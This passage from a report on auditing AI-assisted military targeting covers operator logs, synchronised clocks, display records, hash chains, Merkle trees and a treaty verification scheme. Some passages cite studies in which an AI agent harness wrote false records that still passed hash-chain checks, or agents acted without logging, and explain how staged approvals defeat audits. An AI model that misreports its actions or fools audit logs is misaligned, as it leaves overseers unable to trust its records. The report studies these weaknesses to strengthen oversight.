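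For each release or abort, the log should record the operator's command separately from what the weapon did. American aviation authorities learned the value of this from two Boeing 737 accidents, one at United and one at USAir. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, believed it could quickly have identified any abnormal movement if it had had data on the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. The board had urgently recommended recording both on every 737 that airlines flew, according to an earlier Federal Aviation Administration notice. If a weapon carries on after an operator presses abort, separate records would show whether the operator acted too late, the signal failed to arrive, or the weapon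 received it and did not respond.

### Who acted, and when

In an operations room, someone taking over a shift may leave the previous officer's session open to avoid disturbing the display. The log then records the new shift's decisions under the name of an officer who has left. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a stricter arrangement for remotely operated weapons. The operator and the commander would each hold a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon would not work without the keys. A camera would also film the console and the operator's hands on the controls. Someone else could still use a key, and Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

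Each entry should also record the role in which the person acted. A deputy may have authority to approve targets only while the commander is away, so the log should include the order that delegated the authority and the time it lapsed. Where two people share a set of controls, the log has to show who took each action. US rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (2012) require flight recorders to capture both pilots' inputs on aircraft where either can work the controls independently.

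Comparing entries from different consoles requires clocks that agree. The Federal Aviation Administration calls for all data on a flight recorder to be correlated in time to within one second. UN Regulation No. 157, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule on automated lane-keeping in cars on motorways, allows a timing error of one second either way.

That tolerance is loose for a targeting log. Suppose a crew releases a weapon at 10:09:29 and a supervisor orders an abort one second later, at 10:09:30. If the crew's console runs one second fast and the supervisor's runs one second slow, the log will date the release to 10:09:30 and the abort to 10:09:29, and the crew will seem to have fired after the order to stop.

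Consoles should synchronise their clocks often with a common source and log how far each clock had drifted. They should also number their entries, so that the order of events is still clear if a clock jumps. A similar UNECE rule for cars requires the data to show which entry came first when several share a timestamp. Satellite signals are a convenient source of time, but an enemy can jam them, so the drift entries matter most near the front line.

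### Seven and a half minutes in a fictional log

The following log is an invented example. An analyst reviews one nomination and a commander acts on it, using separate consoles with synchronised clocks. When the analyst approves the nomination, it closes on their screen.

| Time | Person | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | None | Nomination appears in the analyst's queue |
| 10:02:40 | Analyst | Opens the nomination |
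| 10:02:46 | Analyst | Opens the imagery |
| 10:02:57 | Analyst | Closes the imagery |
| 10:03:05 | Analyst | Approves the nomination |
| 10:09:30 | Commander | Releases the weapon |

The file also contained a collateral-damage estimate, which nobody opened.

The nomination arrived at 10:02:00 and was approved 65 seconds later, at 10:03:05. It waited in the queue for the first 40 seconds, until 10:02:40. The analyst then had it open for 25 seconds, and had the imagery open for 11 of them, from 10:02:46 to 10:02:57. A report that gave the time from arrival to approval as the analyst's time on task would overstate it by a factor of 2.6.

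Timestamps in whole seconds are imprecise for intervals this short. If the software drops the fractions, imagery logged as open for 11 seconds could have been open for any time between 10 and 12 seconds. Recording tenths of a second requires almost nothing extra.

The log contains much less about the commander. Six minutes and 25 seconds passed between the approval and the release, but there is no entry for anything the commander opened, so time on task can't be calculated. The commander may have studied a slide in another program, heard a summary from the analyst, or looked at nothing. The commander's console may also never have recorded openings. A missing entry is evidence that something didn't happen only if the software would have recorded it, so each console should record at sign-in which kinds of event it is capturing, and make an entry whenever part of the recorder fails. Likewise,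 the missing entry for the estimate suggests that it went unopened only if the software was recording openings at the time.

Gubrud and Altmann suggest using data from immediately before the engagement command as the primary record. If that record covered one minute, it would begin at 10:08:30 for this strike, more than five minutes after the analyst had finished. A short record may be enough to establish whether a human commanded a weapon to fire, which is the question their proposal addresses. Auditing the whole decision requires a log that runs from sign-in to sign-out.

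### The age of the evidence

A record that an operator spent eleven seconds on an image means little without the date of the image. Database entries usually carry the date they were last changed, which can mislead. If a clerk corrected a street name last week in an entry based on a photograph from 2013, the entry will look a week old.

The log must therefore record separately when a sensor or person made the observation, when an analyst last confirmed the conclusion drawn from it, and when the software fetched its copy. If the Minab reviewers relied on an observation made before the wall between the school and the military compound was built, that observation was at least nine years old, regardless of the date on the database entry.

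Even live video from a drone may reach the operator a second or two after the camera captured it, and a child can come round a corner in that time. Each frame should carry both its capture time and its display time.

### What the software produced

UNECE's rules for cars with automated lane-keeping require the recorder to identify the software version present at each event. A targeting log needs to record the version and settings of the application and of every model it uses. If an administrator lowers the minimum score for adding a building to the target list from 0.80 to 0.70, the list will grow even though the model is unchanged.

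The log should also record the exact output, including any confidence score, and how the screen displayed it. If a model returns a score of 0.62 and the interface shows it as an amber bar marked "likely", the reviewer responds to the bar. Without a record of that display, an investigator may not understand why the reviewer trusted the output. The investigator also needs the score to tell how close it was to the cut-off.

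Saving the output is even more important with generative models, which compose new text or images on request. If an analyst asks one to summarise forty reports about the suspected warehouse, investigators who repeat the request a year later may not get the same summary.

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and most systems then pick one partly at random. Suppose a summary takes 200 steps and, when the model is rerun, each step has a 99% chance of matching the original if all the earlier steps matched. The chance of reproducing the whole summary is then 0.99^200, or about 13%. Many of the changes would be harmless, but one could turn "may contain missiles" into "contains missiles".

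Engineers can switch off a language model's random choice of words so that it always picks the most likely one, but the output may still vary. Computers round long decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when the computer adds from left to right and 0.6 when it adds the last two first. In a large model, the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

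Fixed hardware and specially written software can remove this variation, though they usually slow the model somewhat. Investigators would also need the same model, the same hidden instructions and an unchanged copy of every database the model searched. Saving the text is far easier, since a 500-word summary takes up about three kilobytes.

The log should also store the analyst's request, the documents that the software gave the model and any earlier versions of the answer. Otherwise, an auditor could not tell from the final text that an analyst had asked three times and kept the only summary without a caveat. If the model writes "high confidence", the log should store the phrase as part of the text and not as a score, because it may not be based on a calculation.

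### Three ways to keep the display record

Operators of remote weapons depend on the screen because an interface mediates their sensory connection with the machine, as Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A good record of the display would cover nearly everything these operators can perceive of a target, apart from what colleagues tell them.

Engineers can film the screen continuously, save still images at chosen moments, or store enough data about the screen's state to rebuild it later. The storage figures below are rough illustrations that assume one high-definition screen, a 12-hour shift with 3,000 logged events, video at 2 megabits a second, one megabyte for each still image and two kilobytes for each stored state.

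| Method | Fidelity | Storage per shift | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen video | Everything on the screen, including overlaps and glitches | About 11 gigabytes | Heavy compression blurs small text, and finding one moment is slow without an index |
| Saved images | Exact at the moment of capture, with nothing in between | About 3 gigabytes | A warning can appear and vanish between two images |
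| Reconstructable interface state | A rebuilt screen that investigators can search and enlarge | About 6 megabytes, plus the source files | The rebuilt screen may differ from the original if an old file or software version is missing |

Screen video is the easiest method to explain to a court or a commander. A console with three screens produces 6 megabits a second, or about 65 gigabytes a day. A headquarters can store that easily, but a ship with a weak satellite link would have to keep it on board. The recording must also be as sharp as the original, unlike the clip of the World Central Kitchen strikes that foreign officials saw.

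Taking a still image every second would use 3.6 gigabytes an hour, four times as much as the video, because video mostly stores what has changed since the last frame. Still images make sense when an event triggers them, such as an approval or the opening of a file.

So that investigators can reconstruct an operator's screen, the software logs which records were open, their versions, and the position and zoom of every window. Investigators then load the same records into the same software to see the rebuilt screen. The Vincennes tapes served a similar purpose. But the log contains only the instructions for drawing the screen. If a fault stopped a warning from appearing, the rebuilt screen may show it anyway and make an operator who never saw it look negligent.

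The methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. The interface state is small enough to keep for every event, and investigators can check the screen they rebuild from it against a still image saved at each approval or refusal. Video is most useful when the picture changes quickly, as it does for a drone crew.

### Approvals given by voice or in another application

Commanders often approve strikes by radio, in a meeting or in a chat program, and the targeting application does not record these approvals. To link them to the log, people have to routinely use the nomination's number when they speak or write. Someone at the console then enters the approval, including who granted it and when. The software adds who typed the entry and when.

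Both the time an approval was given and the time it was entered are necessary. If a superior had approved the fictional strike by radio at 10:08:50 and a clerk had entered the approval at 10:11:00, a log with only the clerk's time would wrongly show that the weapon was released 90 seconds before anyone authorised it.

Aircraft investigators have a similar problem matching cockpit speech to instrument data. The US rule, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR), requires the data recorder to capture either each press of the radio transmit key or another signal that synchronises it with the voice recorder. A targeting console could likewise log each press of the intercom switch so that investigators could find the matching words on the audio. For chat, the log should copy the message with its sender and identifying number, because a link alone stops working once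 staff delete the channel.

If nobody recorded the conversation in which someone gave approval, the log entry is one person's account of what another person said, and the software should label it as such. An account is weaker evidence than a recording, but better than no record of the approval.

### One supervisor, many weapons and a lost link

Some weapons select their targets after a person has activated them, so there is no approval of the individual target to log. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that the surroundings trigger such weapons, and that the user does not know exactly what they will strike, when or where. The user instead sets limits in advance. According to Boulanin and colleagues, these can restrict the type of target, the task, the area and period of operation and the weapon's effects, and can include a means of deactivation.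 The log should store the value of each limit, who set it and what information they used. If the plan relied on there being no civilians in the area, the log should also include the evidence for that.

During the operation, the log must record everything that needs the supervisor's attention at the same time. Suppose one person watches twelve drones, and each drone displays an alert 20 seconds before it attacks. If four alerts appear together, the supervisor has an average of five seconds for each, even though each is open for 20. Each entry should therefore list the other alerts on the screen and identify the video feed that was in front at the time.

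A supervisor who never intervenes leaves no entries in the log, so the software has to generate some. Under Regulation 157, a car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. If it asks the driver to take over because they are unavailable, the recorder stores the request and the reason. UNECE also lets the car judge attentiveness by where the driver is looking. A weapons console could similarly log whether someone was in the chair and facing the screen, so that an auditor could at least distinguish a supervisor who was present but did not intervene from one who was absent.

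If the radio link fails, the console can no longer record what the weapon does. The console's log should give the time of the last picture received and whether the screen marked that picture as old, because an operator could mistake a frozen image of a street for live video of a quiet one. The log should also contain the weapon's instructions for what to do if it loses contact, such as returning to base or continuing the mission.

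Investigators depend on a recorder in the weapon for anything that happens later. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, notes that when a car has no human driver, the automated system could hold the only direct record of a collision. Gubrud and Altmann propose a second recorder, on the weapon, to log each shot. They would also have the console send the weapon an identifier for each command. Only a command timed before a shot could have caused it, and finding that command's identifier on the weapon would show that the console and weapon were in contact.

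A munition that explodes on its target destroys its recorder and any data it has not transmitted. If the link fails before the explosion, only the data already stored on the console remains, so the limits and instructions must be in the log before launch.

### Aircraft and cars as models

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. Its data storage system records who or what was driving. Doherty (2021), a co-chair of the UN working group on these recorders, says in the presentation *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that their purpose is to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver.

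The recorder in an automated car logs when the driver turns the system on or off, and whether the driver used the switch or took over with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. It also logs when the car asks the driver to take over, performs an emergency manoeuvre, or reduces or suppresses the driver's input. A weapon that can attack on its own under supervision needs a log of much the same events, including any human command that the system delayed or blocked.

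For decision-support software, a log of who was in control would add little, because a person formally makes every decision and every entry would read "human". Investigators want to know what the person examined, and aviation has gone further in recording that.

Most of the 91 items in the US flight-recorder rule concern the aircraft and its controls, including whether the autopilot was on. The list also covers warnings and the format of the cockpit displays, according to eCFR. An investigator can learn from the format which kind of page was showing, but not every figure on it. In 2018 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted rules on recording what electronic displays show the crew and how the crew operate switches and selectors, as GlobalSpec reports. ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (2021) describes recording switch use through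 the data recorder, with a cockpit camera, or by screen capture if the switch exists only on a display. GlobalSpec adds that experience with image recordings is limited, so aviation has shown that such a requirement can be written but has less evidence of how well it works in investigations.

Both models save space in ways that would not suit targeting. Regulation 157 requires a car to store the start of a lane change only if something more serious, such as a collision, follows within seconds. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which also require a data storage system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reported that one proposal to amend the draft rules specified images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds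 after it. In the fictional log, a recording that began seven seconds before the analyst's approval would start at 10:02:58, one second after the imagery closed.

Ordinary crash recorders in European cars leave out even more. The EU rules published on EUR-Lex exclude information about the driver, the location, and the date and time. Engineers can still use the data to study how crashes cause injuries, but an operator log with the same omissions could not show who approved an action.

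One feature of Regulation 157 would transfer easily. The lane-keeping system cannot start unless its recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the car must normally ask the driver to take over. A targeting application could likewise block approvals while its recorder was down. A unit under attack would need a way to override the block, and the software should log any override as soon as the recorder is working again.

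### The burden on operators

The software can capture most of the fields described here without any help from the operator. This matters because people who already have too little time to examine targets should not spend it filling in forms, and some officers will oppose detailed logging for that reason. The analyst in the fictional log would have spent the same 25 seconds on the nomination with the recorder off. Similarly, if a driver brakes to end automated driving, the car's recorder stores the braking as the reason, so nobody has to type an explanation.

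Automatic capture can slow an old console, so engineers need to test it under the heaviest load they expect. It also puts staff under constant observation. Pilots face the same problem, and ICAO's manual refers to the protections that recordings of crews need.

An analyst who handles 300 nominations in a 12-hour shift and spends 20 seconds typing a justification for each decision will spend 100 minutes on justifications. Many analysts would soon start pasting the same sentence, such as "meets criteria", and investigators couldn't learn from it why an analyst made a particular decision.

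The software should ask for a written reason only when the recorded clicks don't explain the decision, for instance when an operator approves a target despite a warning or departs from legal advice. Designers should also compare the effort needed to approve and to refuse, because a tired operator has a reason to approve if refusing requires a paragraph and approving takes one click. During a self-defence strike, the software could accept a spoken reason or let the operator enter one after the danger has passed, as long as the log shows that the operator entered it afterwards.

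## Making the record hard to alter or forge

Even a complete operator log can be altered, because it is stored on computers that belong to the armed force under investigation. After a strike goes wrong, the people with the most reason to change the log may hold administrator accounts or outrank someone who does. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that insiders may control the logging system itself. Since it may be impossible to stop them from tampering, its goal is to ensure that outsiders can detect it.

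### Six threats to a log

In the fictional strike, an analyst approved a nomination after looking at the imagery for 11 seconds. An investigator who received the log of such a strike months later would have to allow for the following:

- Later editing: an administrator moves the closing of the imagery and the approval five minutes later, which turns 11 seconds of viewing into 5 minutes 11 seconds.
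- Deletion: the administrator removes a warning that the analyst had dismissed.
- Back-dating: a lawyer writes an opinion in the afternoon and dates it 10:05.
- A strike never entered: a crew attacks coordinates that it received by voice, and nobody creates a nomination.
- A shared log-in: two analysts use one account, so either can deny having approved.
- A staged approval: software picks the target and somebody presses "approve" on cue, only to produce the entry.

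Cryptography can expose records that were edited, deleted or back-dated. It helps much less with shared accounts, staged approvals and strikes that were never logged, because in those cases the record was wrong or missing from the start.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line entry or an hour of video, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. If investigators have a hash from the day of the strike, they can compare it with one calculated from the file they receive. If the two differ, the file has been changed.

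An enemy who has the hash of a short log entry could recover the entry by hashing guesses until one matches. If an entry contains only one of 50 account names, "approve" or "refuse", and a time to the second, there are 50 × 2 × 86,400, or 8.64 million, possible entries in a day, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) states that nobody can reconstruct the original information from its hash, which is right for a video but not for an entry this short. To prevent such guessing, the software can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and store the number with the entry.

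One hash protects one entry. To protect the sequence, the software can chain the entries, calculating each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

In a hash-chained log, moving the analyst's approval changes that entry's hash and every hash after it. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain at the gap.

A person who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by editing one entry and recalculating all the later hashes. For a shift of 3,000 events, this takes well under a second. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that work with a shared screen, detects changed or reordered entries but accepts an empty log or one with its last entries missing.

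Digital signatures give limited protection against forgery. The console signs each entry with a secret key, producing a code that anyone can check but only someone with the key can make. An administrator who controls the console usually controls the key too, and so can forge entries. Some systems therefore replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one. Someone who takes over the console at noon then can't forge the morning's entries, but can still forge later ones.

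### Depositing hashes and stamping the time

Somebody outside the armed force has to hold one of the original hashes to catch a rewritten chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a civilian design for logging the actions of AI agents and the people who approve them, argues that a log kept in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but its readers still have to trust the operator. For a targeting log, the outside party could be a court, a parliamentary auditor, an ally or a treaty body. It needs only the latest hash in the chain, because that hash depends on every entry before it. If staff later rewrite or shorten the log, no hash in it will match the deposited one.

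A deposit protects only the entries made before it. If a headquarters deposits a hash every hour on the hour, staff have 50 and a half minutes after the release at 10:09:30 to rewrite the record of it. A unit with a poor radio link might go days between deposits, although a 32-byte hash fits into almost any message. The outside party also has to check the log against the hashes it holds because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log.

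Signed time stamps guard against back-dating. An outside service receives a hash of the record, adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. If a legal opinion is dated 10:05 but its earliest stamp is from 15:30, the stamp does not support the claim that the lawyer wrote it before the strike.

A stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, so it would not expose an approval that staff wrote the day before and kept ready. The software can also show that a record was not completed before a certain time by copying the service's most recent stamp into it, since nobody could have known that stamp in advance. Even civilian designs do not always have time stamping in place. *Mandato* (2026), which covers signed permissions for AI agents, lists legally recognised time stamps for its log as planned work.

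### Proving that one strike belongs to a batch

An armed force that has deposited one hash for 1,000 strikes may later have to prove that a particular strike was among them without handing over the other 999 records. A Merkle tree makes this easy. The software hashes each strike's record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any record changes its hash and a hash at every level above it, including the root.

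With four strikes, an investigator who has the record of the first needs the hash of the second strike and the combined hash of the third and fourth to reach the root. Each additional hash doubles the number of strikes the tree can hold, so ten hashes are enough for 1,024 strikes. The proof for one strike in a batch of 1,000 is ten hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. The investigator hashes the strike record, combines the result with the first of the ten hashes, hashes again, and continues through the list. If the final result equals the deposited root, the record was in the batch when the force made the deposit.

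The exact number depends slightly on how the tree handles a batch whose size is not a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines one such tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Under its rule, 992 of 1,000 entries need ten hashes, and the last eight need only eight because they sit nearer the root. The paper also specifies one marker byte in front of a record and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

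Crosby and Wallach compared a hash tree with a plain hash chain for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with the chain and took 3 kilobytes with their tree. The saving hardly matters for one day's strikes, because 1,000 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes, but it would matter for a log of every click over a whole war. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would process a shift of 3,000 events in under two seconds.

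The same tree can expose a deletion between two deposits. Suppose the log holds 1,000 strikes on Monday and 1,400 on Tuesday. Using the rule from Laurie and colleagues, the force can prove with at most 12 hashes (384 bytes) that Tuesday's log begins with Monday's 1,000 strikes unchanged. It cannot produce this proof if someone has removed any of those strikes.

The protocol also gives whoever submits an entry a signed time stamp as a receipt. If the log later fails to produce the entry, the receipt is evidence of that failure. A targeting application could give operators the same kind of receipt, so that an analyst who had rejected a nomination could prove it even if a superior later had the rejection removed.

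Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can get round their design by showing different people different versions of the log. An armed force could give one root to an ally and another to a parliamentary auditor, and each root would match the version its holder later saw. The two recipients would discover this only by comparing roots. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, outside parties check that a certificate log is operating correctly, also sign it and may keep copies. An armed force could ask several institutions to do the same with its roots, which reveal nothing about the strikes.

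### Tying an approval to one person and one target

Hashing a shared account name does not reveal who was using the account. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a company's AI agent logs three emails while the company's mail gateway records four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record identifies the sender.

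If each officer has a personal card that signs approvals, each approval is tied to a single card, even when officers share a session. Someone else could still use the card, as with the physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, but investigators would have only a few people to question about who had it at the time.

If the card signs only the word "approved", someone could attach that approval to a different building. In Zhao's example, approval of an email counts only if it names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. For a strike, the officer's signature should likewise cover the version of the target file and the aim point. A later change to either would leave the strike without a valid approval. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists a mismatch between approved and executed actions among the threats it is meant to address.

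### The Gubrud and Altmann scheme

Gubrud and Altmann combined several of these tools in 2013 to check compliance with a possible ban on autonomous weapons. Inspecting a drone's software in advance would not work, in their view. States would find it too intrusive, and as Altmann adds, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors had left. The scheme instead checks afterwards whether a person commanded each attack. In the version Altmann restated in 2024, with details from the original, it works as follows:

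1. A state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty body. Inspectors check that the recorders called glass boxes are working and properly installed. The name reflects the fact that their hardware and software are public.
2. During an attack, a "black box" at the control station stores the full record of what the operator saw and did. Another on the weapon stores each launch or shot and its time. Both remain in the state's hands.
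3. The glass boxes store a hash of each record with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this combination a "use of force identifier".
4. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier to the weapon, and the weapon's glass box stores it. The console's time must be earlier than the time of the shot.
5. The treaty body collects the hashes and times during periodic inspections, or downloads them from a national server over a secure channel.
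6. Some months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks for the full records of selected engagements. It hashes what it receives and compares the results with the hashes it already holds.

The stored identifier proves that a link existed at the time of the engagement only if the identifier arrived promptly. If the link was down when the weapon fired and was restored two minutes later, the identifier could still arrive, so the weapon's glass box should also store the time of arrival.

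The identifiers in the treaty body's database include times, so an enemy who stole the database could work out when each console had been in action and how heavily a unit was fighting. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. A state could reveal less by depositing one Merkle root a day, with the times inside the hashed records, but the treaty body would then have weaker evidence of when each attack took place.

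Partial disclosure poses a similar difficulty. The 2013 paper suggests that a state could reveal selected details of an attack and still prove them genuine. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because blurring one frame of video would change the hash. If the glass box built a small Merkle tree from short pieces of the record, the state could disclose ten seconds of video and withhold the sensor's technical settings. The treaty body would have to choose the ten seconds, because the state would otherwise choose those most favorable to itself.

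### Weapons that do not come back

Under Altmann's proposal, a weapon that explodes with its target would send its information to the control station before the attack, and the station would calculate and store both hashes.

This preserves the data but weakens the check, because both records are now kept in the same place by the same people, so agreement between them proves less. Inspectors also lose the identifier stored on the weapon, and with it the separate evidence of a link. The problem affects a large share of modern weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and takes this mass production as a sign that armies expect to lose many of them.

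### Choosing which attacks to examine

Under the 2013 paper's proposal, the treaty body would request records only when there was enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added a possible quota of random inspections, and Altmann allows both random selection and challenges.

Random selection works well against a state that registers its attacks honestly but breaks the rules in some of them. Suppose a state registers 1,000 engagements and the records of 20 would reveal a violation. If the treaty body opens 50 records at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and opening 150 raises the chance to about 96%. The body cannot select an attack that the state did not register.

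Challenges depend on outside signs that something is wrong. Altmann names a battlefield reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could control. He also suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. These signs are grounds for opening a record but are not proof by themselves, since an operator who has been watching a target for an hour can also react quickly. The record can help in the swarm case. If twelve groups of drones manoeuvred independently and the state's records listed only two operators, the state would have to explain how two people controlled them all.

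Kallenborn proposes looking for similar signs without relying on state records. Sensors could measure how quickly drones respond, and specialists could examine the ones that crash. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably acted autonomously, while one without a chip designed for AI probably did not. Finding such a chip proves little. Kallenborn concedes that a mass of drones on pre-programmed routes can resemble an autonomous swarm, and that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Although forensic evidence cannot identify who approved an attack, it can reveal attacks that a state left out of its records.

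### What a matching hash proves

If the treaty body's calculation matches the stored hash, the file has not changed since the glass box hashed it, but the file may have been false already. Inspectors can study the glass box, but its input comes from console software that the state controls. If that software supplies a false record, the glass box hashes it and every later check succeeds.

Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage into a log that is otherwise secure. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) caused a program that runs AI agents to write 28 false or incomplete records, and its hash chain passed verification for all 28. In another test, comparison with a second log kept outside such programs exposed 64 of 66 alterations.

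Strikes that nobody entered in the log are even harder to detect. Suppose an army's log contains 39 strikes, each with an approval. The army may have carried out only those 39, or also a fortieth that nobody approved or entered. The log, the hashes and the deposits would be identical in both cases, so examining them cannot establish which happened. Zhao proves more generally, for AI agents, that an audited party's own records cannot support the claim that every action complied if the party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record. This is true however well the party signs and chains its records.

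Investigators need a second record that the operators do not write. For missiles, they could use the depot's stock record. If the depot issued 42 and received two back, the log should show 40 launches. Decision-support software has no recorder on a weapon, but investigators could match approvals with weapon releases and look for any that lack a counterpart. A senior commander might be able to falsify both records, because the depot and the targeting cell belong to the same armed force. That would take the cooperation of more people than falsifying the log alone, and any of them might disclose it.

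Disproving the claim that people approved every action takes less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's analysis, one confirmed action with no approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim. Journalists could therefore disprove an army's claim by matching a missile fragment to one of its strikes, if the army has produced a complete approval log and the log shows no approval for that strike. Where several forces use the same weapon, as with Turkish-made drones over Somalia, the journalists would first need to establish who fired.

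A staged approval passes every test in the scheme. For example, a weapon's software could select a target and signal the console, and an operator with orders to press the button whenever the signal appears could press it within a second, causing the weapon to fire. The camera would film a real hand on the controls, the console's time would be earlier than the weapon's, the identifier would arrive, and all the hashes would match.

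Gubrud and Altmann raise part of this problem when they ask whether an operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor onto it, or whether saying "Go" is enough when the system offers only one. Their standard requires a commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Taken literally, this would rule out approving a target based solely on a file that software had compiled. A hash can preserve the evidence of what the commander saw, but investigators would have to judge from that evidence whether the commander met the standard. Zhao goes further and treats what an approver understood as impossible to establish, even when every record is present.

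### Unsolved problems and missing prototypes

Altmann sees no great technical hurdle, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, hashing software is widely used, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. He is probably right about the hashing. Making sure that the console passes true information to the glass box is a harder engineering task, and his estimate does not cover it separately.

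Altmann lists the work that remains. Engineers have to develop and test the glass boxes, the algorithms and the connection to the treaty body, at first in simulations. Weapons that destroy themselves need their own rules. Researchers also have to investigate how to include automatic close-in defences, and systematically study cheating and ways to counter it. Tests on military hardware would require states to cooperate, and he says it is unknown whether states will agree to release original records.

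Nobody appears to have published a prototype of the whole scheme, but developers have built and measured some of its parts for civilian software. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that issues durable receipts for recorded decisions, and measures the steps from acknowledging a decision to recovering its record. It treats logging as supporting human oversight but not as enough to fulfil the legal duty of oversight on its own.

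*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that military AI in general offers nothing comparable to the physical measurements that earlier arms treaties relied on, which trained experts could check independently. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives a Cold War example of such a measurement. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures.

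The objection is mainly about predicting how an AI model will behave, and Gubrud and Altmann don't need to predict this because they examine attacks after they happen. It still partly applies to their evidence, because the video of an operator's hands comes from a camera that belongs to the state under inspection, whereas a neutron reading comes from the missile itself.

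## Keeping the record and giving investigators access

A deposited hash can reveal that somebody deleted part of a log, but it cannot restore the missing part. The armed force has to keep the full records, sometimes for years, and then let an investigator read them. Either step can fail even if nobody forges anything. A recorder may overwrite its disk, or an officer searching for a video may not know that another air base has a copy.

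### From the strike to a frozen copy

Computers routinely delete old records to free space, and lawyers call an order that suspends this deletion a legal hold. If a force orders holds only after someone alleges harm, it will lose any records deleted before then. The software should therefore automatically place a hold on everything linked to the nomination's number at every weapon release and every abort. The hold would lapse after a fixed period unless something extended it, such as a report of civilian harm, damage that did not match the estimate, or a complaint from someone in the operations room.

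People also need the power to order a hold, because they notice things that software misses. On 18 March 2019 an American jet bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, while staff at an air operations centre in Qatar watched on live drone video. According to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), an intelligence officer called over an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, who ordered the units involved to preserve nine pieces of evidence, including video. A force should give this power in writing to duty lawyers, commanders and investigators. Only someone outside the chain of command should be able to lift a hold.

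The order has to cover every copy of the record. For a strike that began in decision-support software, that means the console and server logs, the source files in the versions people saw, the weapon's recorder, audio, chat, backups, video from any other aircraft that was observing, and anything the force sent to allies. The order also has to cover private phones, since staff may have used them. The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, referred in its report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to an earlier recommendation to train senior officials better in using electronic devices, partly so that they meet recordkeeping requirements.

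A specialist from outside the unit copies each disk in full, calculates a hash of the copy and seals the original. The custody form lists who took the disk, from which machine and at what time, and both people sign at every handover. If a disk leaves the unit at 11:00 on Monday and reaches a laboratory at 16:00 on Wednesday with no holder named in between, an accused officer could argue that somebody changed it on the way. Investigators could rebut this by showing that the disk still matches a hash taken on Monday and kept by someone else. The form should also list everyone who later opens the copy, because leaks and selective clips come from people with access to it.

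### Logs on a contractor's computers

A targeting application may run on the armed force's own servers or in a company's data centre, and whoever owns the servers holds the log. When the force holds it, the supplier's engineers may still have administrator accounts and keep copies for fault-finding. When the company holds it, a preservation order sent only to the military unit will not stop the company's scheduled deletions.

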